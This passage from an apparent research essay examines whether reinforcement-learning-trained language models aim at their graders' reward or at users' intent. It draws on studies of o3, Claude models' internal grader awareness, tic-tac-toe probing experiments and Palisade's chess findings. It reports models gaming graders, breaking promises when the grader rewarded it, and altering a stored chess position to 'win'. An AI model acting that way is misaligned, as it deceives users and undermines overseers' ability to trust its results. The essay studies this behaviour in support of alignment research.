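units, because practice everywhere else also counts. Variety therefore puts local tricks at a disadvantage. In the toy model, the less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it takes for it to win.

This doesn't fill the gap in the original argument, because following the user's intention is also a general strategy. If it transfers at 10% too, it gets the same 10.9 units. A commenter on *Physics of RL* makes a related point: arithmetic generalises well across environments but isn't reward-seeking. The toy model also assumes that reasoning about reward improves performance on average, which is least likely where the graders are accurate. Variety could make a model rely on some general rule, but only predictable differences between the grader and the user's intention could make it favour the grader.

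Training could also favour general targets other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of several motivations that do equally well in training, and that it has no special advantage over the others.

### What safety training might change

The o3 results come from versions without safety training, so they don't show how the released model behaves. The hypothesis about varied training is about what reinforcement learning favours, not how much later safety training would reverse it.

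Safety training could teach a model to care about what its users and developers intend, or it could teach a model that follows graders that graders now reward good behaviour. Højmark and colleagues worry about the second possibility because the two models might behave identically whenever a grader is present. They also describe a newer model, GPT-5.5, that recognised a conflict between a grader and a user as a test and then wrote the code the user preferred. That is the intended behaviour, but it is weak evidence of what the model would do if it didn't suspect a test.

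A commenter on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* asks how much of a model's reasoning about reward is undone and how much is only masked, and answers that it is "definitely not completely undone". This is an informed opinion, but repeating the experiment before and after safety training would give stronger evidence.

Højmark and colleagues cite some evidence from inside two Claude models during training, reported by Anthropic. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of a grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. Fable 5 therefore used its concept of a grader, at least in training, but this doesn't show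 that it would side with a grader against a user.

### Tic-tac-toe before and after training

A model could learn to satisfy its grader without learning much about the task. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) looked for this in three small language models they trained on tic-tac-toe with GRPO. The models saw one position at a time and earned rewards for a legal move or for the best move, not for winning games. A program found the best move by searching every possible continuation.

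The trained models chose the best move 27% to 76% of the time, compared with 0.4% to 8.0% for untrained models that had to answer in the same format.

Nagar and Tan then compressed the activity in a middle layer of their best model into a two-dimensional map and measured how well categories separated along its main axis. They also trained probes on the original activity. A higher separation score in the table means that positions in different categories lie further apart, relative to the spread within each category. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

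| Category | Separation, before → after | Probe, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 5,285 → 316 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Early, middle or late in the game | 274 → 2,330 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Strategic situation, such as "must block" | 82 → 194 | 0.86 → 0.86 |
| Which boards are rotations or reflections of each other | 26 → 12 | 0.69 → 0.68 |

The separation score for the stage of the game rose about 8.5-fold, meaning that the stage explained about 9% of the variation along the main axis before training and 46% afterwards. The share explained by whose turn it was fell from 49% to 5%. The score for the strategic categories more than doubled, and all the scores were statistically significant, so Nagar and Tan's description of these categories as staying at "noise level" is too strong. The categories did remain far less prominent than the stage of the game.

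The probes, however, could decode the strategic categories fairly well before training and no better afterwards. Training seems to have changed which information dominates the middle layer without adding or removing much. So the low separation scores don't show that the model lacked a concept of a position where it must block.

As in the networks that predict chess moves, information that the model represents prominently may not determine its moves. Nagar and Tan took 100 pairs of similar boards with different best moves, and replaced the model's activity for one board with its activity for the other. In layer 25 of 28, this made the model choose the other board's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 without the replacement. The same change in layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect.

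The models didn't treat equivalent positions consistently, either. When Nagar and Tan rotated or reflected a board, the best model chose the corresponding move only about 57% of the time. Drawing the board as a grid of characters instead of describing it in words cut its accuracy from 73% to 44%. A model that had learned well what makes a move good should have handled both changes better. But these models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so larger models may not share their weaknesses.

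### Not knowing what winning is, or not aiming at it

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, reported in 2025 that reasoning models asked to beat a chess engine sometimes altered the stored position instead of outplaying the engine. At a tournament, altering the position wouldn't count as a win, and an arbiter would restore it.

One explanation is that the models lacked their designers' concept of winning and counted any route to a winning position as a win. Another is that they knew what the designers meant but aimed at something else, such as a result that would pass a check. Both explanations predict the altered position, so we can't tell which is right from the position alone.

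A simple first test would show the model records of other games, some with altered positions, and ask which count as wins. If it accepted the altered games as wins, it would probably lack the concept. Rejecting them would show that it can at least draw the distinction, although it might not use it when playing.

Højmark and colleagues' method could then test what the model aims at. One copy of the model would learn that the grader checks only the final position, and another that it replays all the moves. Both would learn that the user wants a game played by the rules. If only the first copy altered positions, the model would be responding to the grader rather than the user. The second copy would also have to distinguish a position reached by legal moves from an altered one, and that distinction is a large part of the designers' concept of winning.

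The evidence suggests that the late version of o3 had the intended concept but didn't always aim at it. It could describe breaking its promise as deception, and how often it broke it depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. The tic-tac-toe models are a less clear case. They represented strategic situations to some extent, but their inconsistent choices suggest that they understood the game poorly. Nobody tested them on cases where a good move conflicted with a high mark, so their mistakes are no evidence of which one they aimed at.

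A model may also cheat out of habit, without aiming at the mark. A commenter on *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* suspects that o3 aims to "solve the task" only in certain kinds of coding work, and wouldn't seize control of its reward if it could. A model that had learned to edit files whenever a task was hard might also alter a chess position. If it did so out of habit, it should continue even after learning that the grader replays every move, whereas a model aiming at the mark should stop.
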